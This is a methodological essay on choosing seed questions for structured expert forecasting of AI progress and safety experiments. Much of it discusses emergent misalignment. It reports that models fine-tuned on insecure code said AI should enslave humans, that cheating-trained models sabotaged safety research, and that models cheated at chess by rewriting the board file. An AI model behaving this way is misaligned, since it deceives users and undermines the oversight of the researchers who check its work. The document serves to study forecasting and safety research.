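Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict the range in which an algorithm's average performance would fall. Across 1,664 comparisons, the models' ranges contained the true average 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for randomly drawn ranges. The random ranges did better largely because they were wide. Two random points between 0 and 1 enclose a third random value one time in three. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of models on general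 forecasting questions, therefore measures both how often ranges contain the answer and how wide they are, as do the two scores in Cooke's method.

Nobody appears to have collected ranges like these from machine learning researchers for experiments on models. Researchers have chosen between two ideas, estimated the probability that their papers would be accepted, and made a few predictions about particular studies.

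### What each question format can measure

These studies use three formats, and the choice of format can change which expert looks better. Suppose a study compares two training methods, A and B, on a mathematics benchmark, and A scores 3 points higher. Experts K and L both favoured A, but K expected a much larger lead.

| Format | Question | K's answer | L's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
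| Choice between two | Which method will score higher? | A | A | Both right |
| Yes or no | Will A lead by at least 5 points? | 95% | 25% | Brier score of 0.90 for K, 0.06 for L |
| Numerical range | How many points will A lead by? (5%, 50% and 95% quantiles) | 5, 12, 20 | −4, 2, 9 | Result below K's 5% quantile, inside L's range |

Asking an expert to choose between two options tests only whether they can tell which is better. The question is quick to answer and easy to mark, and an analyst can take the correct answers from published tables. But K and L get the same mark, as does someone who guessed correctly. Without a probability, the analyst can't tell whether an expert knows the limits of their knowledge. Adding one, such as "70% that A wins", turns the item into a yes-or-no question.

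Yes-or-no questions let an analyst check whether events that an expert gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and whether the expert gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. The scores depend heavily on the threshold, however. If the question had been whether A would lead by any amount, K would have said about 99% and L about 70%, and K would have had the better score. *rTaste* (2026) has models propose experiments, set a threshold for success and forecast whether each result will pass it. With a human panel, the analyst would need to set the thresholds, since experts could choose easy ones.

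A numerical range shows the direction and size of an error as well as whether there was one. If K's ranges are too high on most seeds, the analyst can see that K overrates new methods and by roughly how much. Neither of the other formats reveals this from so few questions. Ranges also suit Cooke's method. An analyst could apply it to the forecasts that Ning and colleagues collected by treating each best guess as a median and using expected shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 for the four bins. On 20 seeds, a forecaster whose 80% ranges contained half of the answers, with a quarter of the answers in each bin, would have a statistical accuracy of about 0.03.

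## Predictions of AI safety experiments

Safety experiments often test whether a model will do something harmful that nobody intended, so forecasters have fewer earlier results to draw on than when they compare two training methods. The best-known attempt to have safety researchers judge such a result in advance concerns emergent misalignment, which people now often cite as an effect that experts failed to foresee.

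### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. When the team then asked the model about unrelated subjects, many answers were normal, but others were misaligned, meaning they went against human interests or values. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested sleeping pills as a cure for boredom, and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests.

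Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user asked for it for a computer security class. Training on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, did have this effect.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. They had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no, so they checked whether that was true.

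### The survey of researchers

Before publishing their paper on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his coauthors surveyed researchers who didn't know the result. As Evans describes it in a passage quoted in the blog post *on emergent misalignment*, respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it "a little survey" and says he isn't aware of any theory that had predicted the effect.

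Other researchers have repeated the claim that experts failed to predict the result, but the evidence is hard to assess. The ratings and the number of respondents do not appear to be public, and Evans doesn't say in either account how the team chose the respondents. The survey isn't mentioned in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the paper, or in Betley's long replies to the referees in the peer review file. One later account calls the survey pre-registered, but the pre-registration discussed in the review file is for 48 extra test questions for the models.

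Mixing the real results with invented ones was a good idea, because respondents couldn't tell which result the team wanted them to be surprised by. But an analyst can't score ratings of surprise, since "highly surprising" might mean a 20% chance to one person and 1% to another. Detailed outcomes also look unlikely to almost everyone. Someone who expected harmful answers might still not have expected Hitler in particular. If the team had asked for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the percentage of the model's answers that would be misaligned, it could have scored each respondent with Cooke's method.

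### Hindsight bias

After the paper was released, many people said the result was obvious. One commenter argued that the researchers had trained the model to undermine human interests in one area, so broader misalignment was to be expected. Evans replied by citing the survey. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, said that he "wouldn't have called this outcome".

The two referees who wrote reports for *Nature* also disagreed. The first called the spread from insecure code to hostility towards people "very surprising". The second wrote in the first round that the observation seemed novel, and asked what happened inside the model, given earlier work showing that a single internal direction controls whether models refuse requests. In the next round, the second referee wrote that this earlier work made the result unsurprising, and may have thought so all along. Betley replied that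 refusing harmful requests is different from giving harmful answers to harmless ones, and that models trained only to stop refusing behaved quite differently.

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. It is hard to notice because people can usually explain an outcome easily once they know it. One explanation for the insecure-code model's misbehavior on other subjects is that a generally malicious assistant is more familiar from a model's training text than one that is malicious only when writing Python. But Evans points out that neural networks can also learn very specific habits, almost by rote. If the model had behaved well on every other subject, people could have called that obvious too.

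The supplement to the *Nature* paper states that, as far as its authors know, "no one has predicted this type of behavior before". A later commenter on an AI safety forum wrote that emergent misalignment was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier, because training generalizes in many unwanted ways. Both statements can be true, because the commenter expected some unwanted generalization but also said that nobody could know which kind. A forecaster who gives unwanted side effects a 90% chance, spread evenly over nine kinds, gives each kind only 10%.

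A seed question would have required the commenter to give a probability for one specific outcome. Without a forecast made before the result, an analyst can't distinguish someone who would have answered 60% from someone who would have answered 2%, and both may sincerely remember having expected the result. The record has to include the exact question, the probability and the date, since people can later read a vague prediction as covering almost any outcome.

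### How the answer depends on the model and the test

"How often will a model trained on insecure code give misaligned answers?" has no single answer. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight questions the team featured, but only about 6% of the time on the 48 it had preregistered. In one replication, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave them about 6% of the time. In the review file, Betley also lists rates that he and other researchers found after fine-tuning models on subtly harmful advice. The table shows some of these rates alongside results for a base model, a language model not yet trained to act as an assistant.

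| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Bad legal advice | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice | 51% |
| Base model, speakers labelled "User_1" and "User_2" | Insecure code | 5.6% |
| Base model, speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant" | Insecure code | 58.2% |

The last two rows differ only in the speaker labels, and this changed the rate tenfold. An expert who forecast quantiles of 1%, 5% and 20% would have been almost exactly right about one row and far off on the other.

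A question should also state the scoring rules, because they affect the result. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The team dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence (95 for base models) and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. If a third of a model's answers are incoherent, a misalignment rate of 6% among all answers becomes 9% among the coherent ones. Evans adds that the rate varies between copies of a model trained on the same data, so a question should also say how many training runs the result will average.

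Betley told the referees that the exact size of the effect wasn't that important, because it varies with the model and the test questions, and because even a small share of answers urging users to commit suicide would be serious. That is reasonable for showing that the effect exists, but experts answering a seed question have to predict the size. An analyst who doesn't specify details such as the model and test questions will penalize experts for guessing the wrong setup.

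*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual test overstates the effect because it counts answers that don't fit the definition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. An expert could therefore forecast the overall rate correctly but be wrong about which behaviours changed.

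Even the direction of a result can depend on experimental details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few examples of good behavior at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers then found that differences in response length explained most of this effect. When they equalized the lengths, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. An expert who had predicted quick realignment would have seemed right until the lengths were equalized.

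A similar problem affects questions about reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on a task to get a high score. According to Betley, researchers who fine-tuned models on cheating at real coding tasks found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat during a more realistic kind of training and did become broadly misaligned, trying to sabotage safety research. The question "Will a model that learns to cheat at coding become broadly misaligned?" could therefore resolve either way, depending on the study.

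### Why surveys favour surprising results

The team that discovered emergent misalignment already thought its result was surprising when it surveyed experts. A survey is extra work, and a team with an expected result has little reason to run one, so experts are likely to look worse in such surveys than they would on a random sample of safety experiments.

Suppose experts would be wrong about 10 out of 100 experiments. If the teams survey experts on 8 of those 10 but on only 9 of the other 90, the experts will be wrong about 8 of the 17 surveyed experiments, or 47%, compared with 10% of all experiments.

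Selection can also change which expert looks better. Expert M always gives the surprising outcome a 10% chance, which is the correct rate. Expert N likes strange results and gives it 60%.

| | Brier score on all 100 experiments | Brier score on the 17 surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| N | 0.34 | 0.27 |

N beats M on the surveyed experiments, so performance weights based on those experiments would favour the worse forecaster. This is a practical problem because experts on a panel about AI risk differ in how readily they expect things to go wrong. Seeds drawn from famous safety papers would tend to give more weight to experts who expect trouble, regardless of how much they know. This objection applies less to the survey on the Active Site trial, because the organizers arranged it before the trial ended. For finished studies, the analyst needs to choose experiments by a rule that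 doesn't depend on their results.

Selection is less of a problem if the question set includes a study's control conditions. Evans told the commenter who found the result unsurprising that a good theory would have to explain most of the findings in the paper, including why small changes to the data blocked the effect. For example, the analyst could ask about five conditions: insecure code, secure code, insecure code for a class, numbers with bad associations, and ordinary numbers. Only insecure code and the numbers with bad associations produced much misalignment. Expert P, who gives an 80% chance of misalignment in every condition, gets a Brier score of 0.40. Expert Q, who gives 70% for those two conditions and 20% for the other three, gets 0.06. If the analyst asked only about the headline result, P would have the better score.

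The results of five conditions from one study share a cause, so they count for less than five independent seed questions. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, no set of planned experiments would have included a question about it, because nobody was planning to test for it.

### Forecasts that people recorded in advance

Few public forecasts of safety results have later been graded, and most of those are informal. *On emergent misalignment* contains one with a probability. In it, an AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, gave an 85% chance that emergent misalignment would also occur in a base model. Betley and colleagues later ran the experiment and found the effect. With the "User_1" and "User_2" labels, the rate of misaligned answers was 5.6% after training on insecure code and 1.6% after training on secure code. With the other labels, the rates were 58.2% and 2.6%. The forecast's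 Brier score is about 0.02. If the question had required a rate of at least 20%, its answer would have depended on the labels.

The post also quotes a commenter who expected the effect to be smaller in weaker models and larger in stronger models of the same kind. The supplement to the *Nature* paper reports this pattern, with more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. The commenter made this prediction without having read the paper, but gave no probabilities or effect sizes, so only the predicted direction can be scored.

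In May 2024 Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), published ten predictions, with probabilities, about the contents of Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into recognizable features. He graded his predictions when the paper appeared and concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. Publishing and grading predictions is good practice, but his covered which experiments the team would attempt and report as well as how those experiments would turn out. Ten forecasts about one paper are also too few to judge the forecaster.

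Another researcher described forecasting whether models would cheat at chess when they had no other way to win. The researcher expected models to rewrite the file that stored the board, and some did, but couldn't predict which ones would. Some models also tried tricks the researcher had not foreseen, such as replacing their opponent. Here too, the general tendency was easier to predict than the result for a particular model, and seed questions are usually about particular results.

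### AI models as forecasters of safety research

In 2026, one test measured whether AI models could fill in hidden parts of four safety papers. The organizer split each paper into claims, hid everything except the main claim, and asked each of seven models to propose up to 64 further experiments. Another language model checked the proposals against the hidden experiments.

Together, the seven models proposed all 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from the second, 7 of 9 from the third, and only 2 of 7 from the fourth, a follow-up to the work on emergent misalignment. Results varied more between papers than between models. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as its more powerful Fable 5 on all four papers.

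But a proposal counted as a match whether it predicted the right result or the opposite one, so the test measured how well models guess what researchers will try, not how well they forecast outcomes. The test also showed how hard it is to establish that a forecaster doesn't already know the answer. When the organizer first asked the models whether they recognized each paper, one answered yes for a paper that came out two months after the model's own release.

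A separate project tried to train models to predict how fine-tuning would change them. The researchers wrote sets of questions and bad answers in 100 areas of advice, such as careers and finance. They fine-tuned a copy of a small model on one area and recorded how it answered questions from another. Then they trained the original model to give the same answers after only reading a few examples from the first area. They rated the harmfulness of both sets of answers from 0 to 100 and measured the typical gap. A model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) came closer to the fine-tuned copy's answers than simpler methods did, including on areas it hadn't seen in training, but a model with half a billion parameters did not.

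The researchers doubted that this was a hard test, because a person who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can guess that bad advice in one area will lead to bad advice in others. They wanted to try their method on results that people can't predict, but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The same change has happened for human experts. In early 2025, a question about misalignment from training on bad medical advice would have tested whether an expert could foresee a new effect. Experts can now rely on the published pattern, so the question mainly tests whether they know how strongly the effect depends on the model and the data.

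## Experiment results compared with AI trend facts as seed questions

Trend items have a published pattern from the start, so anyone can look up a benchmark's past scores and extend the line. Whether that is a flaw or an advantage depends largely on the target question.

### Arguments for each kind

Experts can't look up the result of an unreported experiment and usually have no series of earlier results to extend, so they have to work out what an intervention changes compared with what would have happened without it. Many target questions in AI risk require the same kind of estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts estimate each parameter of a risk model at several levels of a measured AI capability. For example, they might estimate how likely an amateur is to break into a company's network with help from a model that solves 20%, 50% or 80% of a set of hacking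 tasks. The question supplies the score, so experts need to know how much a model with that score helps a real attacker, and skill at forecasting scores gives them no advantage.

Trend items are much easier to come by. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a late-2025 survey that asked about benchmark scores, the share of new hires at large technology companies with at most a year of experience, the market value of AI companies per employee, and the power capacity of very large data centres. Many such questions resolve within a year or so from published figures, and an analyst could write twenty in an afternoon. The answers are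 numbers, so the questions suit Cooke's method without rewording.

Many target questions are also about trends. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked the same panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did, the median expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A record of forecasting AI progress seems more relevant to that question than a record of forecasting what volunteers will do with a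 chatbot.

Either kind of seed question can also fail to test an expert's judgement. The median expert on the panel expected very large data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, within the International Energy Agency's published range of 62 to 108. An expert could get this question right by remembering the agency's report. Experiment questions can instead be so hard that nobody does better than chance, as happened when language model researchers chose between pairs of ideas in the study by Wen and colleagues.

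### How well people forecast trends

Specialists often do no better than a simple rule. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al.) describes two tournaments, with 86 and 120 teams of social scientists. The teams received past data and predicted monthly figures for a year on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than a historical mean, a straight line, a random walk (which predicts that the next value will be the same as the last) or the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public.

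The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or figures that moved slowly.

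An analyst can apply simple rules, such as extending a straight line, without a panel, so an expert who only matches them adds nothing. But the rules are useful for checking seed questions. If a straight line predicts an item almost perfectly, the item mostly measures which experts thought to extend the line.

AI benchmarks are harder to predict with a no-change rule because scores have changed quickly, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. The table shows the average probability that participants in the 2022 tournament gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

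| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same thing happened in the newer panel. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The answer to the question is the highest score, so it can't now be lower than 33%.

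According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and testing more models makes such a lucky result more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

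In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the model will complete 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast, and the experts' median would be right only if the record grew by about 10% in the rest of the year.

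### When the answer to a trend item changes

But the experts' median may still turn out to be right. By August 2026, METR had not added another model to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page lists three recent models without measurements, and METR warns there that it shouldn't be treated as a complete record of the most capable models. METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the question resolves on METR's published figures, and METR doesn't publish a longer horizon by December, the forecasts will look very accurate for a reason unrelated to AI progress.

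Even published answers can change. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from about 137 minutes to about 212, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). If an expert had given a median of 140 minutes and a 95% quantile of 200 minutes for GPT-5, the old estimate would be almost exactly at the median and the new one above the 95% quantile. METR also corrected an error in its calculations in March. A question about a time horizon therefore has to name the version of the test and the date on which the analyst will read off the answer.

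Extrapolating a trend can also fail badly when progress suddenly speeds up. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its research team had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper estimates that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The team's earlier forecast was too low even though they had collected the data themselves and knew the trend well.

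### Opposite errors

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but in the two trials of AI assistance they overestimated how much AI would help people. Domain experts did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, where they gave the four AI results about two and a half times as much probability. But in the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters came closest to the results and virologists did worst.

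Superforecasters gave the lower forecasts both times, which made them less accurate when the outcome was high and more accurate when it was low. They also expected less progress on the tournament's climate technology questions. The median domain expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Because domain experts expected more progress in both fields, their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

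If a panel's seeds are all benchmark scores, the highest weights may therefore go to people who expect a lot from AI in general, while seeds drawn only from uplift trials like those of 2025 may favor people who expect little. Either way, the score doesn't show that the expert can tell where AI will do well and where it won't.

The two errors may have a common cause. A benchmark record is the best score that any model has achieved, whereas a trial measures what ordinary participants achieve with a model, including those who use it badly. Someone who bases both forecasts on a single general level of AI ability will tend to guess too low for the record and too high for the trial. No one has tested this explanation.

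The evidence for the contrast is thin. It comes from two trials and about six benchmark questions, and general progress in language models affected all of the benchmarks. The forecasters were mostly different people, and no one has published a comparison of the same people on both kinds of question. Groups also change their views, so a superforecaster's low forecast from 2022 is a poor guide to what superforecasters think now. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030.

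### Experts H and L

Suppose a panel has two new invented experts: H, who has high expectations of AI, and L, who has low expectations. Each answers ten trend items and ten experiment items. H's ranges for benchmark scores are accurate, but H overestimates the effects in trials, so half of the trial results fall below H's 5% quantile. L's ranges for trials are accurate, but half of the benchmark scores are above L's 95% quantile. The table counts how many actual outcomes fall in each bin of each expert's forecasts.

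| Expert and items | Below 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above 95% quantile | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, trend items | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| H, experiment items | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| H, all 20 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.003 |
| L, trend items | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.0003 |
| L, experiment items | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| L, all 20 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0.003 |

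Across all 20 of H's items, the observed shares are 0.30, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. Their relative information with respect to the expected shares is 0.343, and multiplying by 2N = 40 gives a statistic of 13.7, with a p-value of about 0.003. L's pooled shares are the same numbers in reverse order, so L has the same statistic and p-value.

If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, H gets over 99.9% of the weight when all the seeds are trend items, and L gets over 99.9% when all the seeds are experiments. When both kinds are pooled, the experts get equal weight, as they would without any seeds.

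A third expert, R, is mildly overconfident about everything. Of the 20 true answers, three fall below R's 5% quantile, seven in each of the two middle bins, and three above R's 95% quantile. R's statistical accuracy is about 0.10, roughly thirty times the pooled score of H or L. If all three experts' ranges are equally narrow and there is no cutoff, R gets about 94% of the weight, even though H is better than R on every trend question and L is better on every trial. Pooling the two kinds of question guards against giving most of the weight to someone who is merely enthusiastic or sceptical about AI, but it can also discard real knowledge that is limited to one kind.

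An analyst should therefore score each kind of item separately before pooling them. Ten items of each kind are enough to reveal a bias as large as H's or L's. Cooke estimates that ten seeds can distinguish good experts from those who are both severely overconfident and biased in one direction. It takes about 20 to distinguish good experts from those who are severely overconfident but unbiased, and even 50 can't distinguish perfect calibration from mild overconfidence.

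Separate scoring means fewer seeds for each score, though. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tests this trade-off on panels of language models that answered multiple-choice questions in many subjects. With five seeds per subject, separate weights for each subject gave 85.85% correct answers, compared with 86.52% for a single set of weights. With fifty seeds per subject, the separate weights did better, at 87.42% compared with 86.78%. The differences are small, and panels of people may behave differently, but the result suggests caution about separate weights when there are only a few seeds of each kind.

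L's poor score on trends might also reflect a single mistake, if one unexpected model raised most of the ten benchmark scores. Even if the analyst counted the ten items as five to correct for this, H would still get about 98% of the weight on trends.

Calleo points out that one set of outcomes can't fully distinguish a biased expert from a well-calibrated one who met a surprise that affected many questions at once, because in both cases most of the answers fall on the same side of the expert's medians. Trend items collected over several years, with different models setting the records, would help to distinguish them, but a panel that answers all its seed questions in one afternoon can't provide that evidence.

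### Matching seeds to targets

For a target about when AI will reach some level of capability, trend questions are the natural choice. They should cover several unrelated measures, because ten mathematics benchmarks are close to being one question. If the questions ask for dates, scoring only the thresholds that models have already passed favours experts who expect fast progress. Suppose an analyst asks in January when models will pass each of ten thresholds and scores the answers in December, when models have passed four. An expert who answered "this year" every time is right on all four, and the other six aren't scored yet. Asking what the best score will be on a fixed date avoids this bias, but the format then differs from the target's.

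If the target is AI's effect on people, such as how many more novices could carry out an attack, the best seeds are uplift trials. There are few of these, so an analyst may have to add other experiments on human behaviour. Trend items can supplement the experiments but shouldn't dominate, since a high benchmark score doesn't show what people will manage to do with the model.

Experiments on models are the closest match when the question is whether a safety method will work. Suppose the panel must judge whether a certain kind of training will stop future models from deceiving users. An experiment can isolate the method's effect by training copies of the same model with and without it. A trend question, such as how often next year's leading models will deceive users in some standard test, would reveal little about the method because developers change many things between one model and the next.

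Some targets combine a trend and an effect, and the analyst can split them. For example, a panel might have to estimate how much AI will raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure in 2028. The trend is whether models will pass a demanding biology test by then, and the effect is how much a model that passes would help. For simplicity, we can assume that a model that fails the test doesn't help at all.

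| | Chance that models pass | Increase in success if they do | Expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 40 points | 32 points |
| L | 30% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| Average of H's and L's final answers | – | – | about 17 points |
| H's chance with L's effect | 80% | 5 points | 4 points |

If the seed questions have shown that H is good at trends and L at effects, the last row is the better estimate, and it is about a quarter of the simple average. That estimate depends on whether L can imagine the effect of a model that L doesn't expect to exist. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for this kind of conditional judgement, namely the risk of an outbreak given each of several possible trial results.

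### A comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have weighted the same panel by both trend questions and experiment questions and compared the results. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list elicitation among the field's open questions and say that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys come closest, but they used one kind of question at a time. Parry and colleagues ranked people on 12 questions about one trial, while the 2022 tournament's resolved questions were mostly about trends and events.

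Tests of performance weights on held-out seeds don't show whether weights based on one kind of seed work for another. Cooke reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of 62 studies, but each study drew the seeds for setting and testing the weights from the same set. A test across kinds would need to set the weights using experiment results and check them on AI trend facts, or the reverse.

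To run such a test, an analyst could recruit about 60 people with varied backgrounds, including safety researchers, engineers, people who run trials, and superforecasters. Each would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 20 trend items and 20 experiment items. The analyst would choose the experiments by a rule that doesn't depend on their results, and record which study, model and period each item belongs to.

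The analyst then divides each kind of item into nine for setting weights and eleven for testing them. This follows Cooke's advice to set weights on fewer than half of the seeds and keep at least eight, preferably nine, for the test. Calleo advises keeping related seeds together, so all questions about one study, or about benchmarks likely to move with the same model release, should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise an expert who happened to foresee one event would get credit for it twice. The analyst also shouldn't hold out one item at a time for testing. Cooke shows that dropping an item raises the weights of the experts who got it wrong, and the method is then tested on that same item.

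After the split, the analyst combines the forecasts for the held-out items of both kinds in four ways, using trend weights, experiment weights, pooled weights and equal weights. If trend weights do best on trends and experiment weights do best on experiments, the seeds should match the target. If both beat equal weights on both kinds of item, accuracy is a general skill and the cheaper trend items will do. If trend weights do worse than equal weights on experiments, mismatched seeds make the forecast worse, as would happen with a panel full of people like H and L.

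One panel would rarely settle the matter. Cooke calculates that, with ten seeds per study, it takes about 11 studies to distinguish combined forecasts whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time from those whose ranges contain it 60% of the time. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 90 studies.

Comparing individuals needs less data. The analyst can calculate each person's average error on trends and on experiments, and see whether the people who are accurate on one are accurate on the other. Scores from ten items are noisy, which hides part of any real relationship, so the analyst should correct for the noise. Let r(T,E) be the correlation between people's trend and experiment scores, and let r(T,T) and r(E,E) be the correlations between two separate sets of the same kind. A standard formula estimates the underlying correlation as

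r(T,E) / √(r(T,T) × r(E,E))

If two sets of trend items correlate at 0.5, two sets of experiment items at 0.4, and trends with experiments at 0.1, the estimated correlation between the two skills is 0.1 / 0.45, or about 0.22. People who are good at one kind of question would be only slightly more likely to be good at the other. With 60 people, r(T,E) has a margin of error of about ±0.26, so a result of 0.1 would be compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a moderate positive one. With 264 people, the margin would be about ±0.12.

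The experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves of the LEAP survey are a large enough panel for this comparison, and they already answer trend questions. The institute that runs the survey says it looks forward to identifying the forecasters who were most accurate on questions like the one about programming problems and finding out what they believe about other topics. Adding ten or twenty experiments with unreported results to its monthly surveys would show whether those forecasters are also the ones to trust on AI's effects on people and on whether safety methods work.

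## Writing seed questions from experiments that are still pending

Nuclear-safety analysts used unreported experiments as seeds in the 1990s, when the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly studied MACCS and COSYMA, two computer programs that estimate the harm from a reactor accident. The programs depend on quantities such as how far a radioactive plume spreads sideways as it drifts. Some of these quantities can't be measured directly because the experiments would be too large, costly or dangerous, so the project asked panels of experts for ranges and scored the experts on seed questions.

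In a 1995 volume from the project, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) credits Denmark's Risø laboratory, British Gas and several other institutes with helping to collect unpublished experimental data. The project used the data to train and evaluate its experts on how plumes spread and settle. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, explain that such data are useful because the target quantity may be impossible to measure at the distance or timescale of interest, while someone has measured it at a smaller scale and not yet published the result. They also give the statistical accuracy of each panel's combined forecast. The table shows four of the eight panels.

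| Panel | Seeds | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plume spread | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition (particles settling without rain) | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Late health effects | Results pending | – | Not yet scored |

No expert on plume spread scored above 0.13, so the weighted combination did much better than any of them. These scores overstate how well the weights work, though, because the analysts computed them on the same seeds they had used to set the weights. The soil and plant panel did badly under both methods, and Cooke and Goossens conclude that the seeds don't justify confidence in its results. An equal-weight study without seeds would not have revealed the problem.

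The precedent is weaker for AI. A plume's width at one kilometre and its width at fifty are the same physical quantity at two distances. There is no comparable theory for predicting how an effect measured on today's models will change in models that don't exist yet.

### Choosing the studies

Teams are more likely to survey experts about surprising results, as the case of emergent misalignment suggests, so the analyst should choose studies by a rule that ignores results. One option is to draw them from a journal or registry that lists studies before their results are known. For their 2020 pilot of forecasting surveys, DellaVigna and colleagues used three trials that the *Journal of Development Economics* had accepted based on their designs, before there were any findings that could influence the editors' choice.

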